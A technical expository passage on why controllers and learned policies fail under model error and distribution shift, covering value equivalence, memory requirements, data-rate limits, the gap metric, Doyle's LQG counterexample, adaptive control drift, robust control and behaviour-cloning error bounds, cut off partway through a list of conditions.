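Suppose that half power leaves a room at 19 °C or 21 °C with equal probability, and that a simplified model always predicts exactly 20 °C. If v rises linearly with temperature, its average is the same in the model as in the real room. If v is −1 below 20 °C and 0 otherwise, the true average is −0.5 but the model gives 0. The model is therefore value equivalent to the real room for the first v but not the second.

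Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only reduce the set of value-equivalent models. For the set of all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies. They also bound how quickly the set shrinks when the rewards are known. With |S| states and |A| actions, the table of transition probabilities contains (|S| − 1)·|S|·|A| free numbers. If the policies include m sufficiently different ones and the functions include k that are linearly independent, the number that remain free is at most

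|S| · (|S|·|A| − m·k)

For 10 states and 2 actions, the table starts with 180 free numbers. Two policies and five functions leave at most 100 of them free, and two policies and ten functions leave none. If there is only one policy and it always takes the same action in a given state, the 90 numbers for the actions it doesn't take stay free, however many functions are used. The model may therefore be wrong about every action that the policy never takes.

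For a fixed task, discarding detail can improve a controller. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the set of available models is limited, the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent to the real system, even though another model in the set is. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

The aspects a compressed model drops may be relevant to the next task. A new target brings new value functions, and a regulator that plans for it will consider new policies, so a model that was equivalent to the real system for the old policies and functions may fail for the new ones. A model that stored more about the system would help in this case. But if the dynamics change, even a model that was perfect for every policy and value function describes the wrong system.

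### What a regulator must remember about hidden conditions

Sometimes the regulator cannot observe the missing distinction directly. A heating controller that sees only the room temperature, for example, may have to infer that a window is jammed from how the room responded earlier. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about such cases in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* In their setting, each episode takes place in one of several *domains*, which may have different dynamics. The regulator is not told which domain it is in. It observes the states and its own actions, stores a summary of this history as its memory, and chooses each action using only that memory and the current goal.

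The theorem concerns pairs of domains that need incompatible actions in the same state, for the same goal. It makes two assumptions about each pair:

- Every sufficiently good policy reaches that state with probability at least ρ, within T steps.
- In each domain, a set of good actions beats every other action by at least some gap in value, and the two domains' sets have no action in common.

The second assumption matters because different dynamics alone do not require different memories, as Yamin and colleagues note. If one action is near-optimal in both domains, the regulator can use it without identifying the domain. The same condition makes merging harmless.

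Now suppose that the regulator's expected performance, in every domain and for every goal, falls short of the best possible by less than

½ · ρ · γ^T · gap

The theorem then implies that its memory in the shared state must have different probability distributions in the two domains. For example, if ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and the gap is 1, the threshold is about 0.41, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904.

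The proof bounds how much a regulator loses by picking wrong actions. If the shared state comes after t steps, a regulator that picks a wrong action there with probability q loses at least q·ρ·γ^t·gap, so a regulator with a small shortfall must pick a good action with high probability in each domain. Because no action is good in both, its choices must differ between the domains. The choices depend only on the goal and the memory, and the goal is the same, so the memory must differ.

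The result also gives a lower bound on how much the regulator's memory must differ between the two domains. In the numerical example, if the regulator's shortfall is 0.1 and it reaches the state at step 10 in both domains, it picks a wrong action at most 12.3% of the time in each. The total variation distance between the two memory distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, is then at least 1 − 2 × 0.123, or about 0.75. If the two domains were equally likely, someone who could read the memory could guess the domain correctly at least about 88% of the time.

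Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small simulated grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and the regulator knows which. In one domain, the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The corridor gives no clue about the domain. A deterministic regulator that acts only on its position and goal can succeed in at most half of the episodes.

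| Regulator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 88% |
| Recurrent network, states only | 75% |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told the domain | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 78% |

These are averages over eight training runs. The regulator without memory did worse than 50% because the two domains gave it conflicting training signals at the fork, and it often failed to take either branch before time ran out. The recurrent network that received the actions did no better when it was also given the domain, which suggests that its remaining failures came from training difficulties rather than missing information.

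The team then used a simple linear classifier to predict the domain from each regulator's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. On later visits, after the regulator had tried one of the arms, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for the three regulators with memory and no domain label, but was 50% for the one without memory.

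These results illustrate the mechanism but do not test the theorem's threshold. When a regulator first reaches the fork, its memory cannot differ between the domains unless it has been given the domain. The theorem then implies that its shortfall is at least the threshold. In ForkWorld the threshold is only about 0.01, because a regulator that is given the domain loses only about 0.02 by hesitating for one step. The regulators with memory failed in 12% to 25% of episodes, so their shortfalls were more than ten times the threshold.

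A memory that separates two domains need not contain a dynamics model. Yamin and colleagues derive one only under the stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to predict the optimal values of a range of extra goals, each of which tests what the next state will be. If the memory predicts those values to within ε and the goals cover the tests exactly, a decoder can recover each test's average result after any action to within 2ε. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on the states-only recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next cell from the fork in 17% of cases, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next cell. For the regulator without memory, the decoder and the constant guess were each wrong in 28% of cases.

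The theorem applies to regulators that already perform well in all the domains. A regulator trained only with normal controls can reach the optimum without recording how the controls respond, and its training doesn't reward it for recording this. If the controls are later swapped, it may have neither the right rule nor the memory to store evidence of the swap.

### How many bits a feedback loop needs

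For some unstable systems, engineers can calculate exactly how much compression a regulator can tolerate. Consider the system

x′ = a·x + u

where x is now a number, such as how far a balanced pole leans from vertical, u is the controller's action, and x′ is the value at the next step. If a is greater than 1, any error grows by a factor of a at every step unless the controller corrects it.

Suppose the controller can locate x only to within an interval of width 1, and a sensor can send it one bit per step. The best use of that bit is to indicate which half of the interval contains x, which reduces the width to 0.5. The system then stretches the interval by a factor of a, and the controller's action can shift the interval but not narrow it.

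With a = 1.5, the width is multiplied by 0.75 at each step and falls to about 0.06 after ten steps. With a = 2.5, it is multiplied by 1.25 and reaches about 9.3, and no one-bit code can prevent this growth. Three messages would be enough, since 2.5/3 is less than 1. In general, the number of messages must exceed |a|, so the controller needs more than log₂|a| bits per step. This threshold is about 0.58 bits for a = 1.5 and 1.32 bits for a = 2.5.

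Control theorists call this the *data-rate theorem*. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) gives the version for systems with several variables and credits it to Nair and Evans. The data rate must exceed the sum of log₂|η| over the system's unstable eigenvalues η, which are the growth factors of its independent unstable patterns of motion. For example, a system with growth factors of 1.5 and 2.5 needs more than 1.91 bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits a more general version to Tatikonda and Mitter, and a version for noisy systems to Nair and Evans.

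Like the two-bit example, this system can lose regulation because the rule is stale or because the controller receives too little information. Suppose that a disturbance of at most 1 unit also pushes x at each step. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple controller that receives only the sign of x. Once it has settled, the controller applies a fixed-size correction in the opposite direction and can keep |x| below 1/(1 − a/2).

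- At a = 1.5, a correction of 3 keeps |x| within 4.
- At a = 1.8, the old correction of 3 fails. From x = 4, the state moves to 4.2 and then 4.56, and it continues to grow even without further disturbances. But one bit is still enough, because a correction of 9 keeps |x| within 10.
- At a = 2.5, no correction based on one bit per step works.

The limit on |x| also grows quickly as a approaches 2, reaching 20 at a = 1.9, so a compression may become nearly useless before it becomes insufficient.

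If disturbances have no upper limit, one will eventually push the state far outside the range that a fixed code can describe. Kostina and colleagues solve this by occasionally using the bit to report whether x is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller stops acting and tests ever larger ranges until it finds x again. The researchers prove that the number of possible messages this method needs per step is only one more than the whole-number part of a (two for a = 1.5, three for a = 2.5), and no method can use fewer.

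The controller in this scheme relies on its memory of earlier bits to interpret each new one. Lecture notes from Caltech state the data-rate theorem without any limit on memory or processing, so its requirement applies only to the number of bits that reach the controller at each step. A controller that receives enough bits can still fail because it stores too little. The theorem also concerns only whether the state stays bounded. An unheated house drifts towards the outdoor temperature, so keeping its temperature bounded takes no bits, but keeping it comfortable takes some.

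In the examples so far, the designer knows a. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how the required rate changes when the system's parameters are uncertain, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy for a system that grows unpredictably. A controller can sometimes stabilize the system even if a is occasionally large. If a alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 and the controller knows the sequence, one bit per step multiplies the width by 1.25 and then 0.75, which shrinks it by about 6% every two steps. If a rises to 2.5 permanently, no one-bit controller can stabilize the system.

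### Can a regulator have too many states?

All of these results concern regulators with too little information, but Alicea and colleagues claim that a regulator can also have too much. They argue that a regulator with far fewer states than the system cannot reach all possible outcomes, while one with far more states suffers from "oversampling" and ambiguity. In their first hypothetical example, a regulator with 3 states is paired with a system with 6, a mismatch they consider tolerable. In the second, a regulator with 20 states is paired with a system with 3, and they argue that the surplus destroys the regulator's capacity to regulate.

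Ashby's law of requisite variety supports the first half of the claim, with a qualification. Under the law's assumptions, a regulator with 3 responses to 6 disturbances leaves at least 2 outcomes. This is tolerable if both are acceptable, but the regulator fails if only one is. The number of states alone does not determine whether it fails, because a regulator does not need to distinguish states that can share a response.

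The law sets a minimum on the variety a regulator needs but no maximum, so it does not support the second half. A regulator with 20 states can give the same response in many of them and so behave like one with 3. In the two-bit example, a regulator that also stored a third, irrelevant bit would have eight memory states instead of four, and r = 2x + y would still be perfect.

Ambiguity can harm regulation only if it affects the regulator's responses. If extra states make the regulator respond inconsistently to the same disturbance, the minimum outcome entropy rises, as it does with random responses. Alicea and colleagues do not show that extra states must cause this inconsistency.

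A better argument for compressing the state space is that it reduces the computational and statistical burdens of learning, as Abel, Arumugam and colleagues point out in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*. Suppose a regulator has to learn the right response for each state separately, from 60 randomly distributed training examples. With 3 equally likely states, each will appear about 20 times. With 20 equally likely states, each will appear about three times, and on average about one will not appear at all. Unnecessary states leave the regulator with fewer examples of each, which matters less as the amount of data grows.

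Adding memory also does not make up for missing training examples. A regulator that stores both x and y, but trains only while they are equal, has the capacity to treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) correctly but no examples of either.

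## Control theory: models that agree in open loop and diverge in closed loop

A regulator with enough memory and an accurate model can still fail, because feedback can amplify a small modelling error. Control theory has exact examples in which two systems respond almost identically to a test signal, but only one stays stable under a given controller. It also gives conditions that guarantee a controller designed for one system will work on another.

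### Transfer functions, gain and stability

Let y be a room's temperature above its unheated level and u the heater power, and suppose that

dy/dt = −y + k·u

where k measures the heater's strength. If both signals have the form e^(st), taking the derivative multiplies y by s, so s·y = −y + k·u and y/u = k/(s + 1). This ratio of output to input is the system's *transfer function*.

For a sine wave of frequency ω, engineers set s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The transfer function's magnitude is then the *gain*, the ratio of the output's amplitude to the input's, and its angle is the *phase*, which shows how far the output lags behind the input. With k = 1 and ω = 1, the gain is 0.71 and the lag is 45°, or an eighth of a cycle.

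A system is *stable* if every bounded input produces a bounded output. Stability depends on the system's *poles*, the values of s at which the denominator of its transfer function is zero. A pole at p produces a motion e^(pt), which dies away only if the real part of p is negative. The system k/(s + 1) has one pole, at −1, so it is stable.

Feedback moves a system's poles. Under *unity feedback*, the input is the target minus the output. If the system has transfer function P, the closed loop has transfer function P/(1 + P), whose poles are the solutions of 1 + P = 0.

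### Two systems that look alike until the loop closes

Consider the pair

P₁ = k/(s + 1) and P₂ = k/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P₂ is the same room with two short extra lags, perhaps in the radiator and the sensor. If the unit of time is an hour, each lag is 90 seconds. When someone switches the heater on and leaves it on, the temperatures with and without the extra lags never differ by more than 4.5% of their final value. A designer who fitted a model of the form k/(s + 1) to data from P₂ would therefore see a small prediction error.

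Under unity feedback, P₁ has its only pole at −(1 + k), so it is stable for every positive k. For P₂, multiplying out 1 + P₂ = 0 gives

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 1600(1 + k) = 0

By the Routh criterion, all the roots of s³ + as² + bs + c have negative real parts exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab > c. Here, ab > c means 81 × 1680 > 1600(1 + k), or k < 84.05.

At k = 100, P₁ settles at 0.99 of the target within a few hundredths of a time unit. P₂ oscillates at about 44 radians per time unit, and its swings double in size roughly every half unit. This happens because the small lags bring the total delay of P₂ to half a cycle at 41 radians per time unit, so the correction arrives with the wrong sign and adds to the error. The gain of P₂ at that frequency is k/84.05, so when k is above 84.05, the error grows with each trip around the loop.

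Two models can also disagree in open loop and nearly agree in closed loop. Compare k/(s + 1) with k/(s − 1) at k = 100. After five time units of constant unit input, the output of k/(s + 1) is about 99, while that of k/(s − 1) is about 14,700 and still growing. An open-loop prediction test would reject either one as a model of the other. Under unity feedback, however, their poles are at −101 and −99, and their outputs settle at 0.990 and 1.010. This similarity depends on the controller, because at k = 0.5 the feedback is too weak to stabilize k/(s − 1).

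In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2019) plots a pair of each kind and recommends comparing closed-loop responses instead of open-loop step responses. He also shows that a single closed-loop response, such as the response to a change of target, can hide an instability. His example is the system 1/(s − 1) with the controller (s − 1)/s. The factors s − 1 cancel, so the output follows a change of target smoothly, as 1/(s + 1) would. But if a constant disturbance of size 1 enters at the system's input, the output reaches about 74 after five time units and keeps growing.

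### A distance suited to feedback

Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), in *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, proposed a measure of distance between systems that does not rely on open-loop responses. They represent each system by its *graph*, the set of all pairs of finite-energy input and output signals that the system allows. An unstable system also has such pairs, because some inputs keep the output's energy finite, and a stabilizing controller produces such inputs. The *gap* between two systems measures the angle between their graphs on a scale from 0 to 1.

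At a single frequency, where the systems have responses P and Q, the sine of this angle is

|P − Q| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |Q|²))

Gains of 100 and 200 are only 0.005 apart on this scale, while gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart. The scale suits feedback because a loop suppresses errors well at a gain of either 100 or 200, but near a gain of 1 a modest change can determine whether the loop is stable.

Glenn Vinnicombe later defined a version that is easier to calculate. If the two systems pass a test that involves counting unstable poles, his version equals the largest value of this formula over all frequencies. If they fail, it equals 1. Both pairs pass the test at k = 100.

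| Pair, with k = 100 | Open-loop step responses | Under unity feedback | Vinnicombe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/(s + 1), without and with two lags of 0.025 | Within 4.5% of the final value | One settles, one diverges | 0.89 |
| k/(s + 1) and k/(s − 1) | Difference grows without limit | Settle at 0.990 and 1.010 | 0.02 |

A controller has a robustness margin on the same scale, and the controller stabilizes every system whose distance from the model is smaller than that margin. For unity feedback around 100/(s + 1), the margin is 0.71, so the controller is guaranteed to stabilize 100/(s − 1) but not the system with the two lags.

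A particular system can be stable even when the distance exceeds the margin. At k = 50, the distance between P₁ and P₂ is 0.76 and the margin is still 0.71, but P₂ is stable.

Zames and El-Sakkary showed that a feedback loop can tolerate exactly those modelling errors that are small in the gap metric. In *The Gap Metric*, El-Sakkary counts an error as tolerable only if the closed loop remains stable and behaves much as it did before. The gap is therefore the right distance to use, but a designer still has to find out how far the real system is from the model. A step test of the room is poorly suited to finding this distance, because P₁ and P₂ are furthest apart at about 66 radians per time unit, where a step contains little energy and the room barely responds.

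### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Shifts can also affect the disturbances. Under the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, a regulator can completely remove a persistent disturbance, and keep doing so after small changes in the system, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Take the system P = 1/(s + 1) with the controller C = 1/s. This controller is an *integrator*, which adds up the error over time. A disturbance added to the output is multiplied by the *sensitivity function*

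S = 1/(1 + PC) = s(s + 1)/(s² + s + 1)

A constant disturbance has s = 0, which makes S zero, so feedback removes it entirely. This happens because the integrator's output keeps changing until the error is zero. A sine-wave disturbance of 1 radian per time unit has s = j, which makes the magnitude of S √2, so feedback makes this disturbance about 1.41 times larger than it would be without control.

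To remove the sine wave as well, the controller needs a component that can generate it, such as s/(s² + 1). Adding this to the integrator gives a stable loop with the following sensitivities.

| Frequency of the disturbance | Controller 1/s | Controller 1/s + s/(s² + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.69 |

The larger controller handles a disturbance of frequency 1 perfectly, but it is worse than the integrator alone at frequency 1.5. Åström calls this the water-bed effect. Hendrik Bode's formula implies that, for both loops, the logarithm of the sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies. Attenuating disturbances at some frequencies therefore means amplifying them at others. A regulator tuned closely to the disturbances in its training data may amplify new ones.

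The principle is more tolerant of changes in the system. The integrator removes constant disturbances for every system k/(τs + 1) with positive k and τ, even if the designer doesn't know either value. In general, the cancellation survives any change that keeps the loop stable and lets the system pass constant signals. When a window jammed open in the heated house, the proportional controller let the temperature fall to 18.3 °C. An integrator would bring it back to 20 °C if the heater could supply the necessary 8,000 watts.

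However, the loop with the integrator becomes unstable above k = 20.5 if the system has the two extra lags of 0.025. It is also unstable for negative k, where heating would cool the room. An integrator cannot correct for a faulty sensor, because it brings the sensor reading, not the room's temperature, to the target.

This claim about internal models is stronger than the good regulator theorem's, because the controller must reproduce a process that unfolds over time. But that process is the one that generates the disturbance, so the integrator contains no description of how the room loses heat.

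### An optimal regulator with almost no margin

A regulator can be optimal for its model and still fail after a tiny change in the system. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, and assumes that sensors measure the whole state. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), if the weights are positive and the cost has no terms that mix state and effort, the regulator is guaranteed to stay stable when the real gain is anywhere from half to twice the modelled gain, or when the loop has up to 60° of extra phase lag.

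Most controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements. The standard solution adds a *Kalman filter*, which is the best estimator for a linear model with Gaussian noise. The combined controller, known as LQG, is optimal for the model. But in 1978 John Doyle showed with a counterexample that, unlike LQR, it has no guaranteed margin.

His system has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
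dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

The sensor measures only x₁, with noise, and w is a random disturbance. The designer assumes that the actuator's gain m is 1. Let q be the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal controller then has a feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and the loop is unstable if m exceeds

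1 + 1/(d·f)

With q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for m between about 0.92 and 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes destabilizes it. Since the gains d and f are always greater than 4, no choice of q and σ raises the upper limit above 1.0625. If both gains are 10,000, the upper limit is one part in a hundred million above 1.

With both state variables measured, the regulator with q = 1 tolerates any m above 0.47. The difference comes from the filter, which uses the modelled value of m to predict the effect of each control action. When the real actuator is stronger than modelled, the prediction is wrong, so the controller acts on a wrong estimate of x₂. This controller has zero regret on the model, but we cannot infer from that its regret on a system that differs from the model by 6%.

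Doyle's system is unstable without control. He wrote that stable examples are easy to construct, but his note contains none. As a remedy, he suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which makes it less than optimal for the real noise. If the designer pretends that the disturbance is a million times stronger than the sensor noise and enters only through the actuator, the limits on m widen to 0.52 and 6.05.

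LQR's guarantee does not cover every error either. A large weight q makes the regulator react faster, so the same phase lag corresponds to a shorter delay. In Doyle's system with full measurements, raising q from 1 to a million increases the phase margin from 62° to almost 90° but reduces the tolerable delay from 0.27 time units to 0.0016.

### Controllers that keep learning

One response to an inaccurate model is to let the controller adjust itself while it operates, which engineers call *adaptive control*. By 1980 researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable, but only under the assumption that the designer knew the system's *relative degree* (the number of poles minus the number of zeros). Unmodelled fast dynamics usually violate this assumption.

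Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens then. The designer believes that the system is 2/(s + 1), and wants it to behave like a reference model, 3/(s + 3). The controller uses

u = k_y·y + k_r·r

where r is the target signal. It changes each gain at a rate equal to the error, y's distance from the reference model's output, times the signal that the gain multiplies. If the designer were right, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the reference model exactly. But the real system has an extra factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which acts as a short lag, much like the two lags in P₂.

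With k_y frozen, the real loop is stable until k_y reaches about −17, but the algorithm can move k_y that far. If the output and the error contain sine waves of the same frequency and in phase, the product of those waves has a positive average, so k_y drifts steadily in one direction. No finite k_y completely removes a persistent disturbance, so the error remains and the drift continues.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases:

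| Target signal | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Unstable after a slow drift |

In the cases with slow drift, the output looked settled for a long time before the loop failed, so an engineer who monitored only the output would have seen little reason for concern. The team concluded that engineers could not confidently use the existing algorithms in practice.

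Rohrs and colleagues chose target signals that would cause trouble, and critics can fairly object to this. They used a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the loop's phase lag is exactly 180°, and made it large so that the failure would appear within a reasonable simulation time. Nguyen notes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that changing the frequency or the initial gains can restore stability, and Rohrs and colleagues conceded that limits on the target signal would help. But a designer does not choose the disturbances, and in the simulations even a constant disturbance eventually destabilized the loop.

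The conclusion was too broad in other respects. The paper's abstract warns of instability "with high probability", but the analysis contains no probabilities. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long, which may be longer than the controller ever runs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It applies to algorithms that have no protection against drift, and researchers have since developed several kinds:

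- The *σ-modification* adds a leak that constantly pulls the gains back towards zero. The *e-modification* makes the leak depend on the size of the error.
- A *dead band* stops adaptation when the error is small.
- *Projection* keeps the gains within a range that the designer sets in advance.

Nguyen, who works at NASA, links the field's concern with robustness to the crash of an X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s. He explains that these methods give up perfect tracking to keep errors bounded. His method, the *optimal control modification*, adds a leak with an adjustable strength ν. In the limit of very fast adaptation, the system from the counterexample is stable if ν is above 0.117. At ν = 0.426 the loop has a phase margin of 45°, but the output settles at about 90% of a constant target.

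The leak can also be too strong. If the uncertain part of the system could destabilize it, Nguyen's proof sets an upper limit on ν that depends on how large the uncertainty might be, so the designer must know a bound on the uncertainty before the controller starts to learn. Nguyen acknowledges that such methods greatly reduce robustness problems but do not eliminate them when the nature of the uncertainty is not completely known.

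More generally, Anderson points out that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so when an adaptive algorithm uses the model to choose a new controller, the change itself may cause instability. To illustrate this with P₁ and P₂, suppose the room is 1/(s + 1) with the two lags of 0.025, and the controller has a gain of 10. The real loop overshoots its final value by about 5%, while the model without lags predicts no overshoot. With noisy measurements, a designer might well accept that model. The model predicts that raising the gain to 100 would reduce the remaining error from 9% to 1%, but that gain makes the real loop unstable.

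The networks that Raisch and colleagues trained on thermostat data failed under MPC for the same reason. An engineer can reduce the risk by changing the controller in small steps and collecting new data after each step, because the model is more likely to remain valid when the new controller is similar to the previous one.

### What robust control guarantees

*Robust control* assumes that the model is wrong. Instead of one model, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set*, a family of systems that should include the real one. Johansson, in lectures at KTH, defines *robust stability* as stability for every system in this set. *Robust performance* also requires every system in the set to meet the specifications. Determining the set is the first step of the method in Schuster's *Multivariable Robust Control* (2023).

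The set usually allows larger errors at higher frequencies. MIT's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* explains that a model is commonly accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones, partly because the modeler may not have thought the fast effects were worth identifying.

Åström gives a simple test. Let T = PC/(1 + PC), where P is the model and C the controller. If the model's error is itself a stable system, the real loop is stable as long as, at every frequency,

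relative error of the model < 1/|T|

Omitting the two lags of 0.025 from the model 1/(s + 1) causes a relative error of 1.14 at 44 radians per time unit. With a controller gain of K = 100, the test's limit at that frequency is only 1.10, so the test does not guarantee stability. With K = 50 the limit there is 1.35, and the error is below the limit at all other frequencies too, so the designer can be sure that the loop is stable. The test uses only the size of the error, so the designer does not need to know its exact form.

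Unlike a low prediction error, this kind of guarantee applies to the closed loop and holds for every system in the set, including rare ones and ones that never appeared in the data. But a larger set requires a more cautious controller. For the room with two equal lags, the Routh criterion gives the following limits.

| Longest lag in the set | K must stay below | Share of a constant output disturbance that remains, at best |
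|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 84 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 44 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 4.0% |

A designer who allows for lags four times as long must accept more than three times the remaining error, even if the real lags never grow. (An integrator would remove the constant part, but it would add phase lag of its own.)

The designer must also choose the set before the shift occurs. Suppose the set includes lags up to 0.025 and the designer picks K = 50. The loop then stays stable until both lags exceed about 0.044, or 157 seconds if the time unit is an hour, which leaves some margin. If a sticking valve and an ageing sensor later lengthen both lags to three minutes, the loop becomes unstable. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only rooms in the set.

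The kind of model error matters as well as its size. A set that contains every fixed lag up to some limit does not automatically cover a lag that varies over time, because a loop can be stable at each fixed value of a parameter but unstable when the parameter changes quickly. The MIT lecture on LQR points out that a designer may have to handle several modelling errors at once, such as one in the actuator's response and another in the strength of a magnetic force. The design must then limit both each error's own effect and its effect on the others.

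Data can help the designer choose the set, but only for tested conditions. Records from the room at a gain of 10 might justify a bound on the lags during that period. They contain no information about how much a valve will stick in five years, so the designer must base that part of the set on knowledge of valves.

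## Learning theory: small errors that lead a controller to unfamiliar states

Behaviour cloning needs no dynamics model, but a cloned policy can still copy the expert imperfectly. Learning theorists have studied how much small copying errors can worsen performance once the policy is in control. Their results range from almost no loss to exponentially growing loss, depending on how they measure the error and what they assume about the system.

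### How a clone causes its own shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A cloned policy violates this assumption because its actions affect which states it meets next. For example, a clone of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane has no examples of a car near the kerb. One slightly wrong turn brings the car closer to the kerb, where the clone's next action is less reliable. The road, the car and the sensors are all unchanged. (A clone can also pick up the wrong cue from the expert's data, which researchers call causal confusion, but it can drift without doing so.)

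Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the cost of this drift. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

clone's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εT²

The argument takes four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone acts exactly as the expert would, so it visits the same states.
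2. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most the clone's error rate on the expert's states at that step. Over all T steps, these error rates add up to εT.
3. After a mistake, the clone may be in a state that the data do not cover. In the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing, so one mistake costs at most T.
4. Multiplying the two gives εT · T = εT².

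With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. No policy's total cost can exceed that, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is also tight. For example, a clone might always make a mistake at the first step but copy the expert perfectly in every later state that the expert visits. Its average error over 100 steps is 0.01, but if the first mistake is irreversible, its total cost is 100. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake at every step, the expected cost is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which mistakes can cancel out. A program that is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item makes about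 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it must use its own previous output.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the learned policy control the system, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
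4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The training data then include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Suppose the final policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states it visits. Suppose also that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

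The proof uses a policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert after that. Letting the learner act for one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step. Over all T steps, the increase is at most uTε. If u = 3, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 3.

The bound grows linearly in T only if u does not grow with T, which requires that the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If the first wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. The ε in this bound is also harder to keep small than the one in cloning, because a single policy must match the expert in both good and bad states. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy nearly as good as the best one for the collected states, but the number of rounds it needs grows with T.

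DAgger requires more from the expert than demonstrations do. The expert must supply correct actions for situations it would never have got into, and an unfinished policy must control the system to create those situations, which may be dangerous in a car, though it is easy in a game. DAgger optionally lets the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, mainly because early policies can waste time in states that a better policy would not reach.

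The researchers tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a program learned to steer from a small image of the track by imitating a human expert. Training the cloned policy on more of the human's laps did not improve it, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The expert here was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could label any situation with an action, which few real experts can do.

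### A better bound for discrete actions

The εT² bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how well a clone performs after training on n complete demonstrations. They analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy by −log p when it gives probability p to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they show that the shortfall is at most on the order of

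R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps does not appear. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly, as DAgger's does when recovery is easy.

This is possible for deterministic candidates because demonstrations quickly rule out those that often depart from the expert. If a candidate departs from the expert in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n demonstrations all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 95% chance that every candidate that fits all the data departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs. With T = 100, the expected loss is then at most about 1. In the older analysis, the same 1% is treated as an error rate per step and multiplied by T², which gives a bound of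 about 99. A clone that always errs at the first step reaches the εT² bound, but a single demonstration would be enough to rule it out.

The result has several conditions:

- The candidates must include the expert's policy. (Foster and colleagues say that the analysis can be extended to cases where they don't.)
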